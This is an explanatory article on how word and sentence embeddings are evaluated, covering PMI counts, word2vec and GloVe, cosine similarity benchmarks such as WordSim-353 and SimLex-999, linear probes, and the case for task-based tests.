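# What similarity benchmarks show about learned representations, and the case for task-based tests

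## Word vectors, similarity scores and trained classifiers

Programs that process language work with numbers, so they represent each word as a list of numbers. Researchers call this list a vector, an embedding or a representation, and larger models also produce one for a whole sentence or other input. An algorithm computes the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus). Most of the individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers need a test to tell whether a set of vectors is good. They have usually compared how similar two words' vectors are with how similar people think the words are. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, objected that the resulting similarity score is hard to interpret. They proposed training a classifier to predict one property of a word, such as its grammatical gender, from its vector.

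### Counting contexts

Nearly all word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has seen the word only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* in similar sentences, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

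The plainest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Choose a window, say four words to either side, go through the corpus, and record how often each word has each other word inside its window. Every word then has a row in a table, and the row is its vector. The textbook's appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, gives these counts from Wikipedia for four words and five contexts:

| | pie | sugar | computer | data | result | total |
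|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 7,703 |
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 4,997 | 5,673 | 473 | 11,716 |

Raw counts are large for common words whether or not the words have much to do with each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word *w* and a context *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

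$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

If we treat the table as the whole corpus, *information* accounts for 7,703 of the 11,716 counts and *data* for 5,673, so we would expect 7,703 × 5,673 / 11,716, or about 3,730, co-occurrences by chance. The actual count is 3,982, which is 1.07 times as many, and the PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 0.09. *Cherry* and *pie* co-occur 442 times, compared with 21 expected by chance, so their PMI is 4.38. *Cherry* and *computer* co-occur twice, compared with 207 expected by chance, so their PMI is −6.7.

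Negative values like this last one are unreliable in any corpus of ordinary size. If two words each make up a millionth of the text, chance predicts that they will occur together with a probability of one in a trillion, and it would take an enormous corpus to show that the true figure is lower still. Positive PMI (PPMI) therefore sets every negative value to zero, which also disposes of the pairs that never occur together, whose PMI would be minus infinity. The table becomes:

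| | pie | sugar | computer | data | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digital | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
| information | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| cherry | 4.38 | 3.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| strawberry | 4.10 | 5.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PPMI has a well-known bias towards rare contexts, and it shows even here: the largest value in the table, 5.51, rests on 19 co-occurrences.

A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and most of its cells are zero. Researchers often compress it to a few hundred columns with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which the rows vary most. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, call the vectors count-based with or without this compression. (Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze draw the line elsewhere and put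 latent semantic indexing, an early method of this compressed kind, among the learned vectors. The wider sense of "count-based" is the more convenient one.)

### Learning by prediction

A learned vector starts out as random numbers. Training then adjusts the numbers, step by step, until they do well at some prediction or regression task. The best-known method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of a software package from 2013 called word2vec. Its task is to tell real neighbours from random ones. Suppose the corpus contains *apricot jam*. The algorithm takes the vector **w** for *apricot* and a second kind of vector, **c**, which it keeps for each word in its role as a context, and computes the probability that *jam* is a real neighbour as σ(**c**·**w**). Here **c**·**w** is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes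 any number into the range from 0 to 1. It also draws *k* noise words at random, *aardvark* for instance, and adjusts all the vectors so as to reduce the loss

$$L=-\Big[\log\sigma(\mathbf{c}_{\text{jam}}\cdot\mathbf{w})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\mathbf{c}_{\text{noise}_i}\cdot\mathbf{w})\Big]$$

This pulls *apricot* towards *jam* and pushes it away from *aardvark*. Nobody wants the predictions themselves. After training, the vectors **w** are the product.

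CBOW (continuous bag of words), the other algorithm in word2vec, adds up the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, fits vectors to the table of counts instead. It makes **w**·**c**, plus one adjustable constant for the word and one for the context, as close as possible to the logarithm of the count, with more weight on frequent pairs.

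Learned vectors are short, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and their dimensions have no labels such as *pie* or *data*. They are still closely related to count-based vectors. As Levy and colleagues recount, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the skip-gram objective reaches its optimum when **w**·**c** = PMI(*w*,*c*) − log *k*. Skip-gram in effect compresses a PMI table without constructing it.

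### From two vectors to a benchmark score

The standard measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths matters because frequent words have longer count vectors, and without the division they would get high scores with most other words. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that uses raw counts of how often words appear near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. In line with intuition, the cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* but only 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

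The cosine of *digital* and *information* drops to about 0.08, however, when it is calculated from the PPMI rows. The drop is so large because the table is tiny. These two words supply 95% of its counts, so both would often occur with *data* and *computer* by chance alone, and PPMI removes nearly everything they share. The effect would be much less extreme in a full-sized table. Still, both calculations use the same words and text, and differ only in their weighting.

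Cosine is a full-space similarity, which means it uses every dimension of the word vectors. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) points out that it does so whether or not a dimension is relevant to the two words being compared.

A similarity benchmark compares many such cosines with human judgement. One of the most popular is WordSim-353, a list of 353 pairs of English words. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs and 16 people rated the other 200, on a scale from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very much related or identical). Each pair's official score is the mean of its ratings. The original data files, reposted in *Restore word pair similarity files* (Reichelt, 2024), include the individual ratings. For *train* and *car*, they range from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.31.

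The rest of the procedure, in the account of Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, is mechanical. Compute the cosine for every pair, sort the pairs once by cosine and once by human rating, and measure how well the two orders agree. Here are five of the pairs with their real ratings and, for the sake of the example, invented cosines:

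| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Cosine (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money, cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| king, queen | 8.58 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| cup, coffee | 6.58 | 3 | 0.38 | 4 |
| train, car | 6.31 | 4 | 0.45 | 3 |
| king, cabbage | 0.23 | 5 | 0.12 | 5 |

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* pairs, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a pair's two ranks,

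$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four of the five pairs are off by one rank, so the sum of the squares is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The score depends only on the order of the pairs, so halving every cosine would not change it. Half of the 0.2 shortfall from a perfect score comes from ranking *train* and *car* above *cup* and *coffee*, which many people would call the better order. Faruqui and colleagues consider the human ranking of such pairs one of the benchmark's faults.

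ACL's *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, a table of published results, shows ρ values from 0.30 to 0.83 on the full list, with GloVe at 0.71. Papers report values like these to support claims that their vectors are better than someone else's. The other common benchmark consists of analogy questions such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", which the program answers with the word whose vector is nearest to *king* − *man* + *woman*.

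### Reading out one property

A word can have many properties, such as a part of speech, a tense or gender, a topic, and several senses. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze call each of these a facet, and they require a good representation of a facet to be accurate and consistent. For example, a representation is fully accurate for gender if any information it contains about gender is correct, and fully consistent if the vector of every word that has a gender contains that information.

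A facet may occupy only a subspace, which is a set of directions within the vector space. In the PPMI table above, the columns *computer* and *data* form a two-dimensional subspace that carries the facet "has to do with computing". In learned vectors, the same information is usually spread over several unlabelled dimensions, and one has to search for the right combination.

A probe is a classifier (or a regression, if the property is a quantity) that learns to predict one property from the finished vectors without changing them. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results, and predicts yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the training words are *digital*, which has to do with computing, and *cherry*, which does not. A probe that gives the *computer* and *data* columns a weight of 1 and the others 0 gets a total of 0.19 for *digital* and 0 for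 *cherry*. It might set its threshold halfway between them, at just under 0.1.

Classifying the training words correctly proves little, because with a few hundred dimensions and few words a classifier can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. The test therefore has to use held-out words, which were not in the training set. Here *strawberry* scores 0 and *information* scores 0.11, so both fall on the correct side, though *information* only just. A serious test would need far more than two words. Success on held-out words is evidence that the vectors of words with the property share something that a classifier can detect.

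Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze state explicitly that linear probing assumes the space divides, at least roughly, into linear subspaces that correspond to facets. They leave testing this assumption to future work.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Similarity benchmarks and analogy questions are point-based evaluations, which treat each vector as a single point and use only full-space similarities between points. A targeted test uses a probe, scored on held-out items, to check whether one chosen property can be read from the vectors. A downstream task measures the vectors by how well an actual application performs with them. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) lists a dozen kinds of downstream task, including parsing, sentiment analysis and picking out the names of people and companies.

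Critics of similarity benchmarks disagree about what should replace them, and the label "task-based" covers both downstream tasks and targeted tests. Faruqui and colleagues recommend "task-specific evaluation", by which they mean downstream tasks. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze want targeted tests, and they find downstream scores nearly as uninformative about causes as similarity scores. If a parser does better with one set of vectors than with another, that is a reason to prefer the first set for parsing, but it does not explain what the second set lacked. A good result in one application also does not guarantee a good result in another. Bakarov reports that scores on different downstream tasks do not correlate, and suggests this is because a program that labels parts of speech works best if all nouns have similar vectors, whatever they mean, while other applications need the differences in meaning.

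Jurafsky and Martin call performance in applications the most important measure of word vectors. That is surely true for someone choosing vectors for a parser, but performance in applications is a poor guide to what the vectors contain.

Researchers have often used similarity scores to answer that second kind of question, with conflicting results. On point-based tests, some papers found count-based vectors as good as learned ones and others found them clearly worse. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze suspected that the tests caused the disagreement. Two words with a low similarity score can still have a property in common in their vectors. For example, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of only 0.08, yet the probe above puts them in the same class. A high score on a benchmark also doesn't show that the vectors distinguish similar words. People rate *king* and *queen* at 8.58 out of 10, so a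 set of vectors in which the two words were identical would lose very little on WordSim-353.

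## What a cosine score adds together

If each facet of a word has its own subspace, cosine similarity is a sum with one term per facet, and the terms can differ greatly in size. A facet with a small term has almost no effect on the score, even if every vector encodes it perfectly.

### A sum weighted by length

Suppose that the subspaces are orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another. Each vector is then the sum of its parts in the different subspaces, **a** = **a**₁ + **a**₂ + …, and a part in one subspace has a dot product of zero with a part in any other. Only matching parts contribute to the dot product of two words, so **a**·**b** is the sum of the products **a**ₛ·**b**ₛ. Each of these equals |**a**ₛ||**b**ₛ| times the cosine of the angle between the two parts. Dividing by the lengths of the whole vectors gives

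$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\sum_s \frac{|\mathbf{a}_s|}{|\mathbf{a}|}\,\frac{|\mathbf{b}_s|}{|\mathbf{b}|}\,\cos(\mathbf{a}_s,\mathbf{b}_s)$$

The formula multiplies each subspace's cosine by a weight. The weight is the share of the first word's length that lies in the subspace, times the same share for the second word. If both words have the same share in every subspace, the weights are shares of squared length and add up to 1. Otherwise they add up to less than 1.

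The PPMI rows for *digital* and *information* show the effect of the weights. The two words have a cosine of about 0.27 in the subspace of the *computer* and *data* columns. But the *result* column accounts for 90% of the squared length of *information* and is zero for *digital*, so that subspace gets a weight of only 0.31 and the full cosine is 0.08.

Now take a made-up case with three facets. Every word has a topic part of length 3, a word-class part of length 2 and a gender part of length 1, so its squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The gender part points one way for masculine words and the opposite way for feminine ones. Compare the Spanish word *gato* (tomcat) with *gata* (female cat), which differs from it only in gender, and with *perro* (male dog), which has the same class and gender but a topic part at a cosine of 0.5:

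| Facet | Weight | Cosine with *gata* | Cosine with *perro* |
|---|---|---|---|
| topic | 9/14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| word class | 4/14 | 1 | 1 |
| gender | 1/14 | −1 | 1 |
| whole vector | | 12/14 = 0.857 | 9.5/14 = 0.679 |

The nearest neighbour of *gato* has the wrong gender. For a masculine noun to come closer than *gata*, its topic part would need a cosine above 7/9, or 0.78, with that of *gato*. Yet a probe that reads only the gender direction gets a total of +1 for *gato* and *perro* and −1 for *gata*. With a threshold at zero it makes no errors at all. (In real vectors the gender part would vary from word to word, and the probe would start to fail once that variation was comparable to the gap between the genders. The length of the topic part would still not matter to it.)

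Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze found the same contrast for grammatical gender in text they generated for the purpose. They also apply the argument to ambiguous words. A rare sense may take up so little of a vector that it hardly affects any full-space similarity, so a poor similarity score does not prove that the sense is missing.

One can also interpret the sum in real word vectors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as independent of each other as possible. Many of the resulting axes have a recognisable topic. For example, the cosine of *ultraviolet* with *light* or *virus* splits into contributions from axes for topics such as spectrum, chemistry and virology.

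Real facets need not be orthogonal. If their directions overlap, the dot product also contains cross terms, such as the topic part of one word times the gender part of the other. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. The argument still holds for one facet at a time, because any vector splits exactly into a part along a chosen direction, such as gender, and a remainder orthogonal to it, but the remainder may still contain information about gender.

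Sentence vectors show a similar mismatch between cosine scores and classifier results. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found that two vectors for the same sentence can be almost orthogonal and still perform about equally well on classifier tests, while two that are close together can perform very differently.

### Frequency and hubs

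Frequency affects the direction of a vector as well as its length, so cosine similarity does not remove its influence. In 2015, Schnabel and colleagues tested six kinds of word vectors and found that a linear classifier could tell frequent words from rare ones in all six, even after they scaled every vector to length 1. Frequency is therefore another facet that adds a term to the cosine score, although people rating the similarity of *money* and *cash* are not asked about it.

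Schnabel and colleagues also took the words in WordSim-353, listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each in one set of learned vectors, and looked up how common the neighbours were. Common words tended to come near the top of the lists, and the relation between frequency and rank followed a power law. Faruqui and colleagues conclude that words of similar frequency get higher cosines than their meanings warrant. That may be right, but WordSim-353 contains many everyday words, so the result would also fit if common words tend to appear near the top of any word's list.

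Words of the latter kind are called hubs, and their vectors have a high cosine with many others. The formula shows one way a hub can arise. Suppose that all vectors have a component in one common direction and that their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other. The cosine of any two words is then the product of the fractions of their lengths that lie in the common direction. Two ordinary words with a fraction of 0.5 each have a cosine of 0.25. A word with a fraction of 0.9 has a cosine of 0.45 with each ordinary word, so it is the nearest neighbour of all of them, regardless of meaning.

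In some newer models, frequency has the opposite effect and lowers cosines. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the rest of the sentence. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled for whether the word means the same in both. *Carry*, for example, has different meanings in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound travelling over water. They predicted "same meaning" whenever the cosine of the word's two BERT vectors exceeded 0.8, a threshold they had tuned on the training data. Among the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, this rule predicted "same meaning" for 25% of pairs, whereas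 experts had labelled 54% that way.

Frequent words still had lower cosines when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. They needed to control for senses because frequent words tend to have more of them, which might explain the lower cosines by itself. The effect also appeared in a second dataset, with graded ratings and pairs of different words.

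Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. More frequent words had larger balls, with a correlation of 0.62 between the radius and the logarithm of frequency. If a ball grows while it still touches the line of another word's vector, it covers a wider range of angles, and a smaller part of it lies close enough to that vector to count as similar. Zhou and colleagues work this out only for two dimensions. They also concede that it does not explain why a frequent word has low cosines with its own other occurrences, which is what the 25% figure is about.

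The effect of word frequency on cosine scores is also hard to correct. When Zhou and colleagues used cosines to predict the human ratings in the second dataset, adding frequency to the regression raised the variance explained from 44.3% to only 44.6%.

### Dimensions that dominate the score

A transformer computes its vectors in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosines between the vectors of randomly chosen words in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. The cosines averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Taken at face value, this would mean that GPT-2 ends up with nearly the same vector for every word. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

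Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to a few dimensions. Dimension *i* contributes *uᵢvᵢ*/(|**u**||**v**|) to the cosine of **u** and **v**, and they averaged each dimension's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of words or word pieces from Wikipedia. They did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all transformers with 768 dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99% or more of the average cosine.

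In XLNet's final layer, the largest dimension has a mean of 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The largest dimension therefore contributes about 32,400 to the squared length and the other 767 together contribute about 460, so one dimension accounts for almost 99% of the total.

A dimension like this might be harmless. If it had the same large value for every word, it would raise all the cosines but leave their order more or less intact, and a benchmark score depends only on the order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The table gives the share of variance explained, using the final layer of each transformer:

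| Vectors | One dimension removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| word2vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.99 | 0.95 |

No small group of dimensions matters much in word2vec or GloVe, but removing three of the transformers' 768 dimensions substantially changes which words count as similar.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these dimensions also matter to the model's predictions by setting single dimensions to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had very little influence on the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. The dominant dimensions often took unusual values for full stops and for the first position in the input, which should not drive a measure of word meaning. Simple corrections, such as centring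 and rescaling each dimension, brought the cosines closer to human ratings. All four models date from 2018 and 2019, and the figures may be quite different for later ones.

### Rescaling that changes the cosines and nothing else

The weight of a direction depends on its length. If we double the gender part of every word in the *gato* example, the squared length rises from 14 to 17. The cosine with *gata* falls to 9/17, or 0.53, and the cosine with *perro* rises to 12.5/17, or 0.74, so *perro* is now the nearer neighbour. The vectors still contain the same information, and the probe still makes no errors.

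Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in one common kind of model, training leaves such scale factors completely open. Their model recommends items, such as films, to users. The data are a table *X* with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training looks for two smaller matrices *A* and *B*, each with one row per item and *k* columns, such that *XABᵀ* comes close to *X*. The rows of *B* are the item vectors and the rows of *XA* are the user vectors. The dot product of a user vector and an item vector is the model's prediction of that user's interest in the item. One version of training minimises

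$$\|X-XAB^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\,\|AB^{\top}\|^2$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second term, known as regularisation, is a penalty that discourages the model from fitting noise.

*A* and *B* enter this expression only through their product. Take any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on the diagonal, and replace *A* by *AD* and *B* by *BD*⁻¹. This stretches or shrinks each dimension of the user vectors and does the reverse to the item vectors. The product does not change:

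$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top}=A\,D\,D^{-1}B^{\top}=AB^{\top}$$

All predictions and the whole training loss therefore stay the same, but the cosine between two items does not. A small invented case with one user and two items shows how far it can move:

| Item vectors | User vector | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
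| first dimension × 3 | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| second dimension × 3 | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

In a more extreme case from Steck and colleagues, *k* equals the number of items, and one permissible choice of *D* makes all the rows of *B* orthogonal. Every item then has a cosine of zero with every other item, though the model predicts just as well. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and trained the model with 50 dimensions. Three plausible choices of scale led to very different results for which items were similar.

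The result depends on the penalty. The other common version of training penalises the two sets of vectors separately, with λ(‖*XA*‖² + ‖*B*‖²). Rescaling now changes the penalty. In the small example, the squared entries of the user and item vectors add up to 9 in the first row, 21.4 in the second and 24.1 in the third. Only rotations still leave the penalty unchanged, and they do not affect cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different kinds of regularisation, but they do not derive this.

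Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) had already shown in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that word vectors have the same freedom. The skip-gram loss depends on the word vectors **w** and the context vectors **c** only through their dot products **c**·**w**. If we multiply every **w** by an invertible matrix *M* and every **c** by the transposed inverse of *M*, no dot product changes. The same holds for GloVe. For this reason, *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) compares two sets of vectors by the co-occurrence probabilities they predict, which this transformation does not change.

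Carrington and colleagues then searched for the scale factors that maximized word2vec's score on WordSim-353, which raised the rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.797. The result shows that two solutions with identical training loss can differ by about 0.1 on the benchmark. It is not evidence that the rescaled vectors are better, because the researchers fitted 300 factors to the same 353 pairs they used for scoring.

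It would be going too far to call the cosines of trained word vectors arbitrary, however. When Carrington and colleagues multiplied GloVe vectors by random matrices, the scores varied widely, but the original vectors were towards the upper end. Training evidently tends to arrive at better scales than chance would, even though the loss does not require it. (Some of the random matrices also nearly deleted whole dimensions, which makes them rather weak competition.)

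Unlike a cosine score, a linear probe can compensate when an invertible matrix *M* transforms the vectors. A matching change in the probe's weights gives exactly the same totals, so whatever was linearly readable before is still readable. In practice the match is not perfect, because the usual training methods for probes penalise large weights.

Cain extended the argument to the hidden layers of neural networks by transforming a layer's vectors and reversing the transformation in the next layer's weights. In a small image classifier, a transformation that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images but did not change any predictions. Cain did not test transformers, where normalisation between layers may limit which transformations can be reversed this way. As with the rescaled word vectors, a researcher introduced the distortion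 after training, so the 37% does not measure how misleading the original cosines were.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) is the most direct reply to Steck and colleagues. Bouhsine accepts their mathematics but blames the training objective. If training has to keep every item vector at length 1, the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely, because that would change their lengths. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the cosine already divides by length.

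Bouhsine's proof requires the items to point in sufficiently varied directions, a condition it does not state. If we scale the two items in the example above to length 1, then multiply the first dimension by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions disappear with many items in varied directions, so the argument holds for practical purposes. It also applies to many current models. Bouhsine lists CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the sentence-transformers family among those that normalise during training.

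The scales in such models are no longer arbitrary, but the facets still have unequal weights. Scaling the vector for *gato* to length 1 leaves one fourteenth of its squared length in the gender direction, and its nearest neighbour is still *gata*.

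## Human similarity ratings and how well they predict task performance

The human ratings behind similarity scores also have problems. The raters for the best-known benchmark had vague instructions and often disagreed, and most lists of rated pairs are short. Researchers have still used the scores to predict which vectors will work best in applications.

### Similar or merely related

Raters for WordSim-353 had to score similarity by how related two words are, and to treat opposites as similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) object in *SimLex-999* that this confuses similarity with association. *Car* and *bike* are similar because both are vehicles with wheels, while *car* and *petrol* are only associated, or related, because they often occur together but are different kinds of thing. As a result of this confusion, raters scored *cup* and *coffee* higher than *train* and *car*, and a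 set of vectors that places *cup* far from *coffee* gets a lower score on the benchmark.

Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from association. They needed pairs that are associated but not similar, so they took 900 pairs from a database in which people had written down the first word that another word brought to mind. They added 99 pairs of unassociated words. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, and *car* and *tyre* as an example of words that are related but not similar. The new list was much harder for word vectors. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016) reports that skip-gram vectors scored 0.62 to 0.70 on WordSim-353 but only 0.27 to 0.34 on SimLex-999.

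An earlier attempt, from 2009, divided WordSim-353 into similar pairs and related pairs. Hill and colleagues point out that the list of similar pairs contains no associated words with a low rating, so vectors that reflect only association would still do well on it.

Faruqui and colleagues remark that it is less clear whether word vectors should capture similarity or association. Hill and colleagues themselves say that similarity matters for compiling a thesaurus, while association may be more useful for sorting texts by topic.

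Ambiguous words cause a different problem. *Bank* and *money* have a rating of 8.5 in WordSim-353, which makes sense only for the financial kind of bank. Word2vec and GloVe have a single vector for each word, which blends all its senses. Suppose the vector for *bank* has a component of 0.8 in a financial direction and 0.6 in a river direction, and *money* points exactly in the financial direction. Their cosine is 0.8. If the vector for *bank* omitted rivers, the cosine would be 1, so the less complete vector would fit the rating better. *Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) gives a similar example, in which *stock* and *oil* have a rating of 6.34 but *stock* and *egg* only 1.81, because the raters thought of the stock market and not of a shop's stock.

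A benchmark from 2012 avoids this ambiguity by having people rate words within sentences. Hill and colleagues decided against this because choosing the senses and sentences is subjective and would require many more ratings. They also argue that the other word in a pair usually makes the sense clear. It does for raters, but the cosine still uses the same vector for *bank*, with its senses blended together, whatever the other word is.

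### Noise and small samples

Hill and colleagues calculated that the ratings of two WordSim-353 raters have an average rank correlation of 0.61. By 2012, one model had reached a correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings. Researchers often treat agreement between raters as the upper limit for a model, and by that standard the problem was solved.

However, this comparison is unfair to the raters. The model's score is its correlation with the average of 13 or 16 ratings, and averaging cancels much of the individual disagreement. A single rater's correlation with the average of the others is 0.76, slightly better than the model's. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.61 between individuals implies that the average of 13 raters correlates at about 0.98 with the shared opinion. A model that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would therefore get that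 score.

The raters of SimLex-999 agreed somewhat more, with an average correlation of 0.67. Clearer instructions probably helped, but Hill and colleagues also dropped 99 of their 500 raters, nearly all for agreeing poorly with the rest, which may explain part of the improvement.

Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. A rank correlation requires all the pairs to be ordered, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether *dog* and *cat* are more similar than *banana* and *apple*. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, doubt that such comparisons make sense. Wang and colleagues think people would find it easier to rank several words, such as *trophy*, *tableware* and *cucumber*, by their similarity to a single word, such as *cup*.

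The lists are also short. Faruqui and colleagues count ten, with between 30 and 3,000 pairs and an average of 781. None has a standard division into pairs for tuning and pairs for testing, so anyone who adjusts a method until its score goes up is tuning on the test data. The 300 scale factors that raised word2vec's score on WordSim-353 by 0.1 are an extreme case. Splitting the lists would prevent this but make them even shorter. One remedy is to tune on one list and test on all the others.

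With so few pairs, a small difference between two scores may be due to chance. If one set of vectors scores 0.70 on WordSim-353 and another scores 0.67, whether the first would also score higher on a different set of 353 pairs depends on the number of pairs and on how similarly the two sets of vectors rank them. If their rankings are almost the same, an unlucky choice of pairs lowers both scores about equally, so even a small gap is informative.

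Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, used this to calculate the smallest gap that could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest gap if the two rankings correlate at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Charles | 30 | 0.306 | 0.138 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough | 65 | 0.206 | 0.092 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
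| MEN | 3,000 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The gap of 0.03 in the example can be significant only if the two rankings have a correlation above 0.9. A larger gap may not be significant, because the calculation assumes the most favourable case. Researchers had rarely checked whether such gaps were significant. Rastogi and colleagues mention an improvement on WordSim-353 reported in 2014 that is below even the 0.039 threshold.

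### Word vectors in applications, 2015 to 2022

These flaws would matter less if similarity scores predicted results in applications. Several groups tested this between 2015 and 2022. Most of the vectors they used are now outdated, but the reasons for the results still apply.

Schnabel and colleagues compared six kinds of word vectors, all with 50 dimensions and based on Wikipedia. They used them for noun phrase chunking, which means finding where phrases such as *the old house* begin and end, and for deciding whether a film review is positive. The table gives rank correlations times 100 for WordSim-353 and F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, for the two applications:

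| Vectors | WordSim-353 | Chunking | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 64.0 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 54.8 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 54.4 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 49.8 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 32.9 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 19.5 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

The word vectors rank in almost the same order on WordSim-353 as on film reviews (ρ = 0.94), but their order on WordSim-353 is almost unrelated to their order on chunking (ρ = 0.06). Faruqui and colleagues cite these results as evidence that similarity scores do not correlate strongly with performance on downstream tasks, including sentiment analysis, but the last column of the table does not support the claim for sentiment analysis. The chunking results are also rather weak evidence, because only 0.22 points separate the best vectors from the worst, and the program scored 93.78 without any word vectors.

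Schnabel and colleagues also showed people a word and the nearest neighbours that each of the six methods found for it, and asked them to pick the neighbour most similar to the word. Ranking the methods by these choices gave much the same order as the similarity benchmarks did. The benchmarks therefore seem to measure something that people perceive, whether or not it is useful for applications.

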